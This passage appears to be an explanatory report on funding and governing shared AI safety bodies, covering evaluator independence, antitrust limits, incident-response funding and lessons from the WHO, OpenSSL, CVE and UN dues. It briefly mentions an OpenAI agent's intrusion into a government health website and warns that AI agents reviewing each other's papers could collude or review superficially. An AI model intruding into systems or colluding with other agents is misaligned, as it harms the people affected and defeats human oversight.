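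A seconded employee works for the shared body while the original employer keeps paying them. If an engineer costs a developer $700,000 a year but the body could hire someone suitable for $400,000, the fair credit is $400,000. Secondees know how developers' systems work, but they usually expect to return to their employer and could learn a competitor's weaknesses before they do. It is therefore safer to have them design exercises and train responders than investigate their employer or its rivals. A fixed term, with several months' notice before any recall, would stop an employer from abruptly removing them during a dispute.

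Providing model access takes some of the developer's staff time and risks leaks, but it has no market price because no one else can supply it. The Paris Peace Forum found that most independent researchers rely on access that developers grant and can withdraw. Some jurisdictions have begun to require access, though mainly for regulators and the evaluators they designate. Developers limit access even when they cooperate with each other. Felstead (2025) notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models already open to the public.

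A fee discount for each incident report would reward a company for having incidents, and might fill the body's inbox with trivial reports. It is simpler to require access and reporting as conditions of membership, with no effect on the fee. The membership agreement can forbid developers from ending access during a test, let the body announce any suspension, and let it keep using a member's reports after that member leaves.

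### Earmarking and the World Health Organization

Earmarking restricts a contribution to a use that the giver chooses. A small earmark may not change how the recipient spends its budget. If a testing body plans to spend $5 million of its $20 million budget on biological risks and a developer earmarks $4 million for that work, the body can move $4 million of its own money elsewhere. An earmark of $8 million would force it to spend $3 million more on biological risks than it thinks best. When donors earmark most of the budget, the body has little unrestricted money to offset their choices.

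The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, shows how much control donors can gain over a shared body's spending. In the early 1970s, assessed contributions, the dues that member governments must pay, funded most of its work. By 2020–21 they supplied only about 16% of its budget, because governments had held them almost flat while voluntary contributions grew. Donors earmarked most of the voluntary money for particular diseases, countries or projects, leaving only a few per cent of it for the WHO to spend as it chose.

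Polio benefited most. For years the campaign to eradicate it took about a fifth of the WHO's budget or more, although cases had fallen by over 99% since 1988. Non-communicable diseases such as heart disease, cancer and diabetes cause roughly three-quarters of deaths worldwide but attracted much less money. The polio spending may still have been worthwhile, since it is part of the reason cases are so rare, and polio workers also helped with other outbreaks. But some African countries came to depend on polio money for staff and laboratories they needed for other purposes, which put those posts at risk if donors lost interest in polio.

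Earmarks also gave rich donors influence that they don't get under the WHO's voting rules, which give each member state one vote in the governing assembly, however much it pays.

In May 2022 the members agreed to raise assessed contributions in steps until they equal half of the 2022–23 base budget, which covers the regular programmes but not polio eradication or emergency appeals. They aimed to reach that level by 2028–29, or by 2030–31 at the latest. They approved 20% increases in 2023 and 2025, which raised the two-year total from about $0.96 billion to $1.38 billion.

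The United States, the largest contributor, left the WHO in January 2026, a year after President Trump gave notice. According to the WHO, it still owed about $260 million in dues for 2024 and 2025. At its usual share of 22%, it would have owed about $300 million more for 2026–27. The second increase was worth about $230 million, so the American departure more than cancels it unless other members cover the gap.

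The WHO had already cut its planned base budget for 2026–27 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. The approved dues equal about a third of the reduced budget, up from 22% in 2022–23. Part of that rise comes from the budget cut, and members still have to approve the remaining dues increases.

A new AI safety body could avoid the WHO's position by requiring from the start that, for example, at least 70% of its cash be free of conditions. It could accept earmarked money up to the amounts in a budget its board has already approved. It would lose some donors as a result. A foundation that funds only biosecurity may give nothing if it can't name the purpose, and its money is worth having if the body was going to do the work anyway.

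### Why a company should not pay its own evaluator

An earmark influences which tests a body runs. When a company pays its own evaluator, it can also influence the results, even without making threats. Suppose an evaluator gets $3 million of its $6 million annual income from one developer, and thinks a harsh report would cut the chance of another contract from 90% to 50%. Publishing the report would then cost it $1.2 million in expected income next year.

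Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, compare this with the energy company Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions in consulting fees from the company and overlooked signs of fraud. They add that evaluators may own shares in a developer, often because they used to work there, or may hope to work for one later. They write that research on financial auditing shows such incentives push findings in management's favour.

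Good experimental evidence shows that changing who pays auditors can make their reports more accurate. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) changed the rules for about half of 473 factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories polluted less.

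The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the central pool achieved by itself. Chimney smoke is also easier to remeasure than an AI model's ability to help someone build a weapon, which two competent evaluators may disagree about.

Evaluators who work without a fee still face some pressure because they need developers to invite them back. This worried METR's staff during their unpaid review of the Hugging Face attack.

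### The AI Assessment Fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose a central pool for AI, the AI Assessment Fund. The leading developers would pay into it, perhaps with help from philanthropists, and the fund would choose and pay the evaluators. An independent non-profit would run it, with advice from industry and civil society.

One proposal is for each company to pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. The proposal puts the leading companies' capital spending at the time at $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would pay about $10 million to $50 million. It describes this as similar to what large listed American companies pay their auditors. The fund would grow automatically as companies built more data centres.

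The formula could miss rented chips, because capital spending includes chips that a company buys but usually not those it rents. If two developers each used $10 billion of new computing capacity, the one that bought it would owe $5 million, and the one that rented it from a cloud company might owe nothing. The fund would have to count rental payments too, or charge the cloud company. It would also face the problem described earlier for revenue, since a company like Alphabet uses the same data centres for AI, search and video.

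Besides the central payment, the fund would set minimum qualifications for evaluators and approve testing methods. It would rotate evaluators after a set period so that none became too close to one developer. Evaluators would have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

The plan is weakest at its first step, in which Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to convene the founding members and provide the initial funding, possibly by expanding its AI Safety Fund. They cite the Meridian Institute's management of that fund as a precedent for independence. But Meridian has since closed, and the Forum, which the developers finance, now runs the fund itself. An administrator therefore needs enough reserves to survive, and a successor that isn't an association of its largest contributors.

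A developer could also stop paying. If six companies paid $25 million each, one angry company could cut the budget by a sixth. That is still a risk, but it is much less dangerous than an evaluator losing half its income, especially if the fund has signed contracts covering the next year's work.

### An international evaluation consortium

*An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) proposed an organisation whose members would include both developers and independent evaluators. Besides distributing money, it would coordinate testing, write standards quickly and advise governments.

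A developer would apply to the consortium before training an advanced model. The consortium would decide whether the model was at the frontier, based mainly on the computing power involved. Evaluators would test frontier models continuously, including by having experts try to make them misbehave, because these models might have unexpected abilities. Models similar to the previous generation would have to meet equally strict standards, but evaluators would not need to search as hard for unexpected abilities.

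For each frontier model, the consortium would divide the testing among several evaluators according to their strengths. One might test whether the model would help with biological weapons, and another might test it for deception. Each would write a report and recommend approving or rejecting the model. The consortium would license evaluators for particular risks and set the prices for their work. If too few evaluators wanted to work on a risk, it could raise the price for that work.

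Gruetzemacher and colleagues also suggest keeping evaluators anonymous so that a developer couldn't punish an evaluator for rejecting its model. They admit that this may be unrealistic in a field where so many people know one another. If a report described an unusual biological test, readers could work out who wrote it even without names.

| Threat to independence | Safeguard in the AI Assessment Fund | Safeguard in the consortium | What remains |
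|---|---|---|---|
| A developer picks a lenient evaluator | The fund chooses | The consortium assigns several | Developers may influence whoever makes the choice |
| An evaluator fears losing income | Central payment and rotation | Set prices and anonymity | A large contributor can leave |
| An evaluator owns shares or wants a job | Rules for the profession | Licensing, mostly for skill | Few experts have no ties to developers |
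| A developer limits access | Protected complaints and sanctions | Application before training | Only the developer can open its systems |

The consortium's use of several evaluators is an advantage, because a developer would have to influence all of them to hide a serious problem. But the consortium has more power to abuse than the fund does. Limiting the number of licences could keep out a new evaluator with better methods, and developers would be members of the body that issues the licences. The fund is easier to start because it needs only an administrator and a few willing payers, but it would leave each developer to decide what to do about a bad result.

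### Cohere's objection

Pooling money weakens each developer's influence over its own evaluator, but it could give the largest developers joint control over everyone else. In September 2026, Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Gomez agreed that AI needs rules, but wrote that "the dispute is over who writes them", who takes part and whose interests the rules protect.

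The three companies were then working on the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, a planned industry-funded body. AI Central's newsletter article *The "Safety" Cartel* explains how controlling it could help them. A company that helps set a safety threshold has some influence over whether and when a competitor's model passes it. For example, a rule might require 50 experts to spend three months attacking each new model. A company with thousands of engineers could easily comply, while a small one might miss its only chance to sell a product before a rival did.

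Gomez isn't a neutral critic, because Cohere competes with these companies and would gain from lighter rules. The developers he criticises aren't neutral either. The design of the body matters more than either side's motives, and a fundraiser can offer three changes.

Open membership would let any developer join if it accepted the same confidentiality rules. The Frontier Model Forum admits only companies that can build or deploy frontier models, which excludes many of the companies that a common standard would affect. But a larger group is more likely to leak confidential information, so the body could let all members vote on standards and send details of an unrepaired flaw only to those that have to repair it.

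Independent board seats would stop contributors from outvoting everyone else. Suppose a board has three members from large developers, two from smaller ones and four with no income from any developer, and a new standard needs six votes. The five industry members couldn't adopt a standard alone, but the independent members and the smaller developers could adopt one over the large developers' objections. The large developers could still threaten to stop paying, so the board also needs reserves and money from other sources.

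**Low fees for small firms** would hardly affect the budget. In the bands suggested earlier, the smallest contributors paid $500,000, which is 2.5% of revenue for a company that earns $20 million. The pool could charge such a company $10,000 instead. Compliance usually costs small firms more than the fee. If a standard required $3 million of testing for each model, a small company would struggle to pay even with the discount, so the pool should pay for part of its tests.

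Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that whoever controls a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, has power over how people understand AI progress. They add that private companies spend too little on good benchmarks because each company captures only part of the value, like the actors in the running example.

One proposed solution is to publish the procedures but keep the current questions secret, under independent governance. Secrecy stops developers from training their models on the answers, but it would be useless if a developer's representative on the board could read the questions first. Only independent staff should therefore see them.

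Gomez's objection applies much less to incident response, because a response team doesn't decide which models a company may sell. Keeping the team separate from the body that writes standards would let smaller developers pay for emergency help without endorsing rules they think favour their rivals.

### What US antitrust law allows

Antitrust law also addresses the danger that competitors will use a joint body against others. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts normally condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or limit output without considering their benefits. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

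A safety motive isn't in itself a defence to an antitrust claim. In 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, one expert cites that decision to argue that agencies can't accept less competition in exchange for more safety.

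Felstead nevertheless thinks that testing one another's models, sharing incident reports and jointly building models for safety research are unlikely to raise serious concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a legal commentary, likewise separates technical information about threats from discussions of release dates, training investment and the pace of development. For a shared safety body, these distinctions suggest the following division.

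| Subject | Probably lawful | Doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Fees to an independent administrator for testing or response | Agreeing to raise customers' prices to recover the fees |
| Incidents | Details of a flaw, an attack or a repair | Sales, customers' contracts or launch plans |
| Testing | Designing tests together and sharing results | Promising to stop work when a rival's model fails |
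| Evaluators | Published qualifications open to all | Fixing evaluators' prices or limiting their number |

The last row is a problem for the consortium that Gruetzemacher and colleagues proposed in 2023. They call their proposal "price fixing" and note that US antitrust law applies to non-profits too, though they hope for an exception. A fund that chooses evaluators and negotiates each price separately would be legally safer.

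Felstead considers a plan in which every developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor and agrees to pause if the auditor finds a dangerous ability in any developer's model. A court might treat these contracts as a joint restriction, even though no developer has signed one with a rival, because one company's failed test would reduce another's output. The auditor can reduce this risk by reporting the danger to every developer and letting each decide what to do.

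#### Existing protection

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 protects some joint research. Companies that notify the government of a joint venture can limit private antitrust claims to actual damages instead of the usual triple damages. Courts must also judge the venture under the rule of reason. Joint testing probably qualifies, according to Felstead, but the law excludes agreements to divide markets and many exchanges of commercial information. It may not protect an agreed pause.

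A 2015 law also created an antitrust exemption for companies that exchange information about cyber threats or help one another respond to them. Congress gave it an expiry date, so an organiser should check that it is still in force. It would suit an incident like the attack on Hugging Face better than one where a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, because the second isn't a cyberattack.

#### Whether the authorities have issued guidance

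The federal antitrust agencies, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), published general guidelines for collaboration between competitors in 2000 but withdrew them in December 2024. In February 2026 the agencies asked the public what should replace the guidelines, according to Winston & Strawn's *FTC And DOJ Request Public Comments* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported that the agencies were still revising the guidelines in July.

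The old guidelines might not have helped the largest developers much anyway. They presumed that most collaborations were lawful if the participants had a combined market share of no more than 20%, or if at least three independent research efforts could compete with theirs. The developers that a shared body most needs would probably fail both tests.

In September 2026 Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the government was considering whether to extend its 2014 guidance on sharing cyber threats to AI. He offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern, but none had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators for something much broader, an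 exemption covering a coordinated slowdown. Mondaq reported that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was suspicious and said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging".

Most of the experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce quoted in November also opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance, so they evidently didn't think the agencies had provided enough. On December 3 the Justice Department published a memo on corporate use of AI. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, describes it as a reminder of companies' existing legal obligations, with particular attention to internal controls and criminal misconduct. As described, the memo doesn't tell developers which joint safety projects they may fund.

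A shared body can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter without waiting for general guidance. In the letter, the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a specific plan. The request should describe who will pay, what information members will exchange, who will see it and how new companies can join. A favourable letter would not prevent lawsuits by private parties or state attorneys general, though a court might find the department's reasoning persuasive.

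The organiser can reduce the remaining risk by leaving revenue figures with an outside accountant and invoicing each company separately. A lawyer can also attend members' meetings to stop any discussion of prices or launch dates.

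## Keeping contributors paying

A shared safety body has to raise money every year, even when nothing goes wrong. Contributors give most readily just after a disaster, and many stop once the memory fades. OpenSSL and the CVE list, which protect much of the world's software, both received hurried funding after years of neglect.

### OpenSSL before and after Heartbleed

OpenSSL is free software that encrypts the traffic between websites and their visitors. In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that let attackers read passwords and encryption keys from a server's memory. More than half of the world's web servers relied on the software, according to Dark Reading's *After Heartbleed, Tech Giants Fund Open Source Security*.

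Almost none of the companies that used OpenSSL gave anything. Steve Marquess, who ran the project's finances, told LinuxInsider that it had received less than $2,000 in donations the year before, and that this was typical. Support contracts brought in the rest of its income, but Krawczyk reported that the total had never passed $1 million a year and that the project had one full-time employee.

Initial donations after Heartbleed came to only about $9,000, mostly from individuals, according to IT Pro's *OpenSSL founder warns more support and funding needed to prevent another Heartbleed*. Marquess wanted enough to employ half a dozen people.

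Large companies followed within three weeks. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports shared software, launched the Core Infrastructure Initiative to pay for neglected projects. Ars Technica reported that 13 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, had each pledged at least $100,000 a year for three years, or $3.9 million in all. The foundation's director said most had agreed almost before he finished asking. Five more companies had joined by late May, when The Linux Foundation (2014) named the first projects it would fund.

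The Initiative paid for two people to work full-time on OpenSSL for three years and for a security audit. The Linux Foundation's *Answering the Call for Werner Kochs Everywhere* adds that the Initiative made possible the OpenSSL team's first meeting in 15 years. But OpenSSL (2023) later described this money as a "short-term interim measure". By 2023 the project had eight corporate sponsors, but their gifts varied too much from year to year to support hiring anyone.

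The companies seem to have kept their promise, which ended after three years. The AI Safety Fund seems to have followed a similar course, with one collection in 2023 and no known second one. The same pattern nearly began again in software after December 2021, when researchers found a serious flaw in Log4j, another free component used almost everywhere. An industry group drew up a two-year security plan costing about $150 million, and six companies pledged $30 million towards it.

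A careful company can still value a response service more after an attack on a rival and less after quiet years. Suppose a serious incident would cost it $50 million, and the service would prevent half of that loss. If the company puts the chance of an incident at 2% a year, the service is worth $500,000 a year to it. After seeing a rival attacked, it might raise the estimate to 10%, which makes the service worth $2.5 million a year. After three quiet years, the estimate drifts back down, even if the service helped keep those years quiet.

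Anyone raising money for a response team should have a staffing plan and a draft agreement ready before the next incident. The companies that joined the Initiative in April 2014 agreed within days. A fundraiser who starts writing the budget after an incident may not finish it until finance departments are no longer worried.

### The CVE list and its one payer

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public list that gives each known software flaw its own number, so that everyone knows they are discussing the same flaw. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs it. More than 460 organisations worldwide assign the numbers, but the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) pays for the programme.

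On April 15, 2025, MITRE warned that its contract would lapse the next day. KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025) quotes MITRE's warning that a break in service would harm national vulnerability databases, security tools, incident response and critical infrastructure. MITRE would have kept the existing entries online but added no new ones.

CISA extended the contract that night, after a day of alarm across the industry, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025). The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* reported that the extension would last 11 months. The contract is valued at $57.8 million in federal records.

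The rescue did not change how costs were divided. Thousands of companies depended on the list, and their complaints persuaded CISA, which was already paying for it, to continue. CISA was in A's position in the running example, and the list's users had no more reason to contribute than before.

The scare did do lasting harm. The Stack's *CVE board member launches new CVE Foundation after MITRE crisis* reported that, within a day, a member of CVE's board had announced a new foundation to take over the work and a Luxembourg response centre had launched a decentralised numbering system. The EU's cybersecurity agency has since launched its own list. These are sensible precautions for users who can't control an American budget, but a common list is useful because there is only one, and a flaw with three different numbers is easier to overlook.

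Spreading the cost among software companies would reduce dependence on CISA, and CISA (2025) said it was evaluating other sources of funding. It also opposed privatising the list, because software companies may prefer to keep their flaws quiet and contributors could gain influence over what the list includes. CISA has an interest in keeping control, but the danger is real, since a vendor paying a tenth of the budget would be well placed to argue that its latest flaw was too minor to list.

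The CVE programme's funding is steadier in 2026. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reported that CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract. According to its sources, the programme had apparently moved from competing for leftover money to a protected line in CISA's budget. CVE Board minutes (2026) record an assurance that there was no "funding cliff" in March, but also that a board member again asked to see the contract and the secretariat could not provide it. Users can expect the funding to continue, but they do not know its amount or end date.

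The work is also growing, so even a payment that never lapses can become too small. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reported more than 67,000 new entries by September 18 and a forecast of 96,000 for the year, with AI tools speeding up the discovery of flaws.

Congress may write CISA's role in the cyber vulnerability programme into law through a planned addition to the 2027 defence bill, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program*. In August, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* that officials welcomed a stronger foundation but warned that rigid rules could stop the programme from adapting.

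### The gap between pledged and paid

A binding duty to pay does not guarantee payment. The UN charter requires members to pay dues, but the UN collected only 76.7% of those dues in 2025, according to a letter from Secretary-General António Guterres that WZDM quoted. Unpaid dues reached a record of nearly $1.57 billion at the end of that year.

The number of members that pay is a poor guide to how much money is missing. UN News (2025) reported that 145 of the 193 UN members had paid in full by early December. In May 2026 a UN official put unpaid regular-budget dues at $2.8 billion, of which the United States owed $2.04 billion, China $429 million and Japan $152 million. These three members owed about 94% of the total.

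Contributors can also pay in full but too late for the money to be useful. Human Rights Watch's *The UN Funding Crisis and Human Rights Work* (2026) reports that China finished paying its 2024 UN dues on December 27 of that year and its 2025 dues on October 29. China's year-end balances would not show these delays, but with the United States also behind, the UN's regular budget lacked nearly half its money for all of 2024 and ten months of 2025.

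Voluntary pledges are weaker still. Governments pledge to the Global Fund for three years at a time and pay in instalments. In 2025, while part of its previous round was still unpaid, the Fund cut $1.43 billion from grants it had already allocated to countries. Its next round, in November 2025, raised about $11.3 billion in pledges, compared with $15.7 billion three years earlier and a target of $18 billion.

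A donor can fail to pay even when it intended to keep its pledge. A legislature may approve less than a minister promised, a new chief executive may cut the programme, or a condition attached to the pledge may go unmet. A response team should therefore base its hiring on the cash it expects to receive. Suppose it has $20 million of pledges, of which $12 million is under contract and $8 million needs approval each year. If it expects to receive 95% of the contracted money and 60% of the rest, it can plan on $16.2 million.

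### Remedies and how each can fail

**Multi-year pledges** let a body offer permanent jobs, and contributors are most willing to sign them soon after an incident. But if six companies sign equal three-year pledges in the same month, all the income ends at once, as the money for OpenSSL's two staff did. The body can avoid this by asking two companies to sign for one year, two for two years and two for three, then renewing each pledge for three years, so that no more than a third of the income is up for renewal in any year.

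In a fixed replenishment round, a body asks all its donors for money at once. Each donor can see what the others are offering, and ministers and chief executives have a deadline for deciding. This suits conditional cooperators, who give when others do, but a round held in a bad year can reduce income for the next three years. The Global Fund held its last round while several large donors were cutting foreign aid. A small body could hold a public round every three years for new projects and fund salaries through staggered contracts with donors.

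Publishing who has paid costs almost nothing. The UN keeps an honour roll of members that pay within 30 days, and 55 governments made the list in 2026. ISHR, a human rights organisation, compares the dates on which each government finished paying since 2019. Publicity probably works best on contributors that care about their reputation and owe sums they can easily pay. The United States has been willing to appear on the list of debtors. A public record can also discourage payment, since a finance director who sees that half the members are late may conclude that lateness is normal. It helps to publish payments when they arrive and to contact late payers privately first.

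**Reserves** give a body time to replace a contributor. In the earlier example, a team with a $20 million budget spent $14 million on salaries. A reserve equal to six months of salaries, or $7 million, would cover the loss of a $4 million-a-year contributor for 21 months. But a reserve is useful only if the body may keep it, which UN rules made difficult. Global Policy Forum's *How the UN funding crisis will worsen in 2026* gives the example of an approved budget of $1 billion, of which the UN spends $900 million. The UN must credit members with the remaining $100 million, even if unpaid dues mean that it received only $800 million.

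In early 2026, this rule forced the UN to return $227 million that it had never collected. It had begun the year with no cash reserves, according to Hindustan Times' *At United Nations, people were fetching shawls*. Human Rights Watch's *UN Takes Key Step to Ease Financial Crisis Fueled by US, China* (2026) reported that the General Assembly has since suspended the practice for a four-year trial, so the UN now returns only money it received and didn't spend. A new safety body should write into its founding agreement that it keeps unspent money up to a stated limit. Without a limit, contributors may see a growing balance and decide that the body doesn't need their money that year.

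The UN's only formal penalty for unpaid dues is Article 19 of its charter, under which a member loses its vote in the General Assembly once it owes about two years of dues. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Venezuela had lost its vote because of $38 million in unpaid dues.

The United States came close to the same penalty. In September 2026, a week before world leaders met in New York, it paid $725 million towards the regular budget and $102 million for peacekeeping. Reuters' *US pays $725 million to UN* reported that this removed the risk of losing its vote in 2027, although it still owed $1.312 billion to the regular budget. The timing suggests that the rule had some effect. But the rule let a member keep its vote while owing well over a year's dues, and an American official had said that any payment would depend on further UN reforms. A large contributor that pays late can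 gain some of the influence it would get from a voluntary gift.

An AI safety body could suspend a member's voting rights after 90 days of late payment instead of two years. It should apply the rule to small and large members alike, and tell them so before they join. Some companies won't care about losing their vote, especially those that joined for the alerts and never attend meetings. To get their money, the body would have to withhold a service.

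### Charging members and shutting out others

Banks already pay for shared warnings through the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center, founded in 1999. It charges members according to their size and gives them warnings, analysis and places in joint exercises. For some years it also had a free category for institutions that received only the most urgent alerts. Centres like this label each item to show how widely recipients may share it, so they can restrict a report about one bank's weakness to a few people and publish a general warning the same day.

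A similar centre for American state and local governments was free to its members until autumn 2025 because the federal government paid for much of it. When federal support ended, the centre introduced fees based on the size of each member's budget. This may be fairer to federal taxpayers, but the towns and school districts most likely to drop out are those with no security staff of their own.

OpenSSL is the best evidence that selling services can sustain a public good. Since 2020 its main income has come from support contracts, which companies buy to get help with their own systems, while everyone else still gets the software free. By August 2023 it had just over 70 contracts, enough to pay eight people full-time. Sponsors' gifts couldn't reliably pay for one full-time worker.

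Some of those customers pay for repairs to old versions that OpenSSL no longer maintains for the public. A company that neither pays nor upgrades keeps running software with known flaws, and its own customers bear part of the risk. OpenSSL can defend withholding these repairs because anyone can move to a newer version without paying. Its case would be much weaker if there were no free alternative.

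Withholding warnings can cost the members more than it earns them, because containment often depends on whoever does the least. Suppose 30 members each pay $200,000 a year for alerts, and once a year the body learns of a flaw that ten non-members share. If nobody warns them, each has a 5% chance of becoming the base for an attack that costs the members $4 million. The expected cost to members is

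10 × 0.05 × $4 million = $2 million a year.

If free warnings led three members to stop paying, the body would lose $600,000. Withholding the warnings would make financial sense only if at least ten members stopped paying.

Charging non-members for emergency help seems like a fair compromise, but the right price is hard to set. If membership costs $500,000 a year and a company has a 10% chance of needing the team in any year, a bill below $5 million makes it cheaper on average to stay out and pay for help when needed. But a $5 million bill might lead a company with a misbehaving agent to delay calling. It would be safer to contain the attack for free and charge the company for rebuilding its systems.

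| Service | Who should receive it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Contact line for reporting incidents | Everyone | The team needs to hear about incidents wherever they start |
| Warning of a flaw that attackers are using | Everyone affected | One unrepaired system can endanger the rest |
| Stopping an attack that is spreading | Everyone | Delay harms paying members too |
| Details of a flaw that nobody is exploiting yet | Those able to repair it, members or not | Wider circulation could tip off attackers |
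| Rebuilding one company's systems | Members first, others at full cost | The company gets most of the benefit |
| Exercises, training and tailored analysis | Members | Leaving others out adds little immediate danger |

The members-only training and analysis in the last two rows have to be good enough that companies will pay for them. If they aren't, restricting urgent warnings to paying members is a dangerous way to raise the missing money.

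A body can also require members to contribute information or work in return for access. In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) considers such a rule for groups of AI agents that publish research, under which agents must review others' papers before submitting their own. He warns that it could lead to superficial reviews and collusion. Similarly, a company that must file four incident reports a year to keep its membership could file useless ones, so someone has to read them and send poor ones back.

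### Signs that a contributor is drifting away

A contributor that is losing interest rarely says so. It may pay a month later than last year, offer to renew for one year instead of three, ask to replace cash with computing credits, or send a junior employee to meetings that a vice-president used to attend. Funding a rival service is a stronger sign, although European governments have had good reasons to build a second list of software security flaws while still taking part in CVE.

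A contributor's support may be at risk when the person who argued for the payment leaves. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*, reported in October that Lindsey Cerkovnik, who helped oversee CISA's work on tracking software flaws, would start a new job in November. CISA had also had budget cuts and changes of leadership. This doesn't show that CISA will reduce its support for CVE, and the protected budget line should help. But a new official may not know why the agency pays, so someone from the CVE programme should explain it before the next budget.

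Once a year, a requester can check the following for each contributor:

- the date on which the money arrived, compared with the due date and with earlier years;
- the name of the person who now approves the payment, and whether that person has ever met the response team;
- whether the payment has its own budget line or comes from whatever is left over;
- the date on which the commitment ends, and what the body would have to cut if the contributor left;
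- how often the contributor used the service, including the alerts it acted on and the exercises it joined.

The last item helps to explain the others. A company that uses the service constantly but pays late may have a slow finance department or be confident that nobody will cut it off. The body can respond by setting a firm due date and withdrawing training places from companies that miss it. A company that pays promptly but hasn't opened an alert since March probably won't renew, and a reminder about the invoice won't help. The response team could offer to run an exercise on the company's own systems, ideally a few months before it sets its next budget.

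## When to replace requests with compulsory payment

A company that no longer wants to support a voluntary body can let its pledge expire. A government can prevent this by making payment a condition of doing business, as American law does for stockbrokers. Compulsory payment ends free-riding among the companies the law covers, but it usually takes years to introduce and gives someone the power to set other people's fees. It is most likely to justify these drawbacks when large beneficiaries do not contribute, when one company's refusal to pay can make the service fail, or when payers can influence the work by threatening to leave.

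### What would justify compulsion

Small companies that stay out rarely justify a law requiring payment, because they withhold little money. In the earlier example of fee bands, ten companies paid for a $20 million service, and the three largest supplied $12 million of it. If those three refused, even many small contributors could not easily replace the $12 million.

Some of the largest AI developers stay out of collective arrangements. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and wants each company to take responsibility for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). In November 2026, ten AI companies and six governments backed the Paris call for AI safety and security, which commits the companies to some independent testing and early warnings. BetaKit's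 *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere signed, but Google, Meta and the US and Chinese governments did not. A company that declines to sign a declaration might still pay for a response team, so a fundraiser should ask it to contribute before concluding that only a law will make it pay.

When a service is only as strong as its weakest participant, as is often true of incident containment, one refusal can undo it. A legal duty to prepare for and report incidents is useful here, and may matter more than a levy. Australia announced plans for such a duty in November, on the day it released the recommendations of a review into an OpenAI agent's intrusion into a government health website. Frontier developers operating there would have to maintain security controls, allow independent evaluation and report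 incidents rapidly, or face "significant penalties", according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The government has not yet decided which companies the law would cover or when it would start.

A developer's threat to leave matters most for testing, because the developer can use it even against a central fund that pays the evaluators. If the law requires the developer to pay regardless of what the evaluator finds, it can't punish the evaluator by withholding the fee. A response team needs this protection less, since its payers usually want it to succeed, but the same argument applies whenever the team investigates one of them.

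A refusal may also mean the request was bad. In the running example, a law could make C pay the equal share of $20 million that it would otherwise refuse, but C would then be $6.3 million a year worse off.

### What compulsion costs

Delay is the most predictable drawback of switching to compulsory payment. After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, Congress took 17 months to pass a law requiring oil shippers to arrange for clean-up capacity in advance. The government didn't begin barring ships without an approved or certified arrangement until August 1993, more than four years after the accident, and that was quick by legislative standards. If Congress moved at the same speed on AI, a response team would need voluntary money for more than four years.

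Compulsion also makes capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulator, more valuable to the companies that achieve it. A company that controls a compulsory body can raise its rivals' costs or keep them out of the market, rather than just annoy them as it could through a voluntary body. This is the danger behind Cohere's complaint about a cartel. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, made a similar charge against Anthropic's proposals for regulation. He called them "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but that makers of small custom models can't, according to an Axios column republished by Ya Libnan as *AI leaders beg* (2026). The column adds that safety advocates worry about small models too, especially those that anyone can download and alter.

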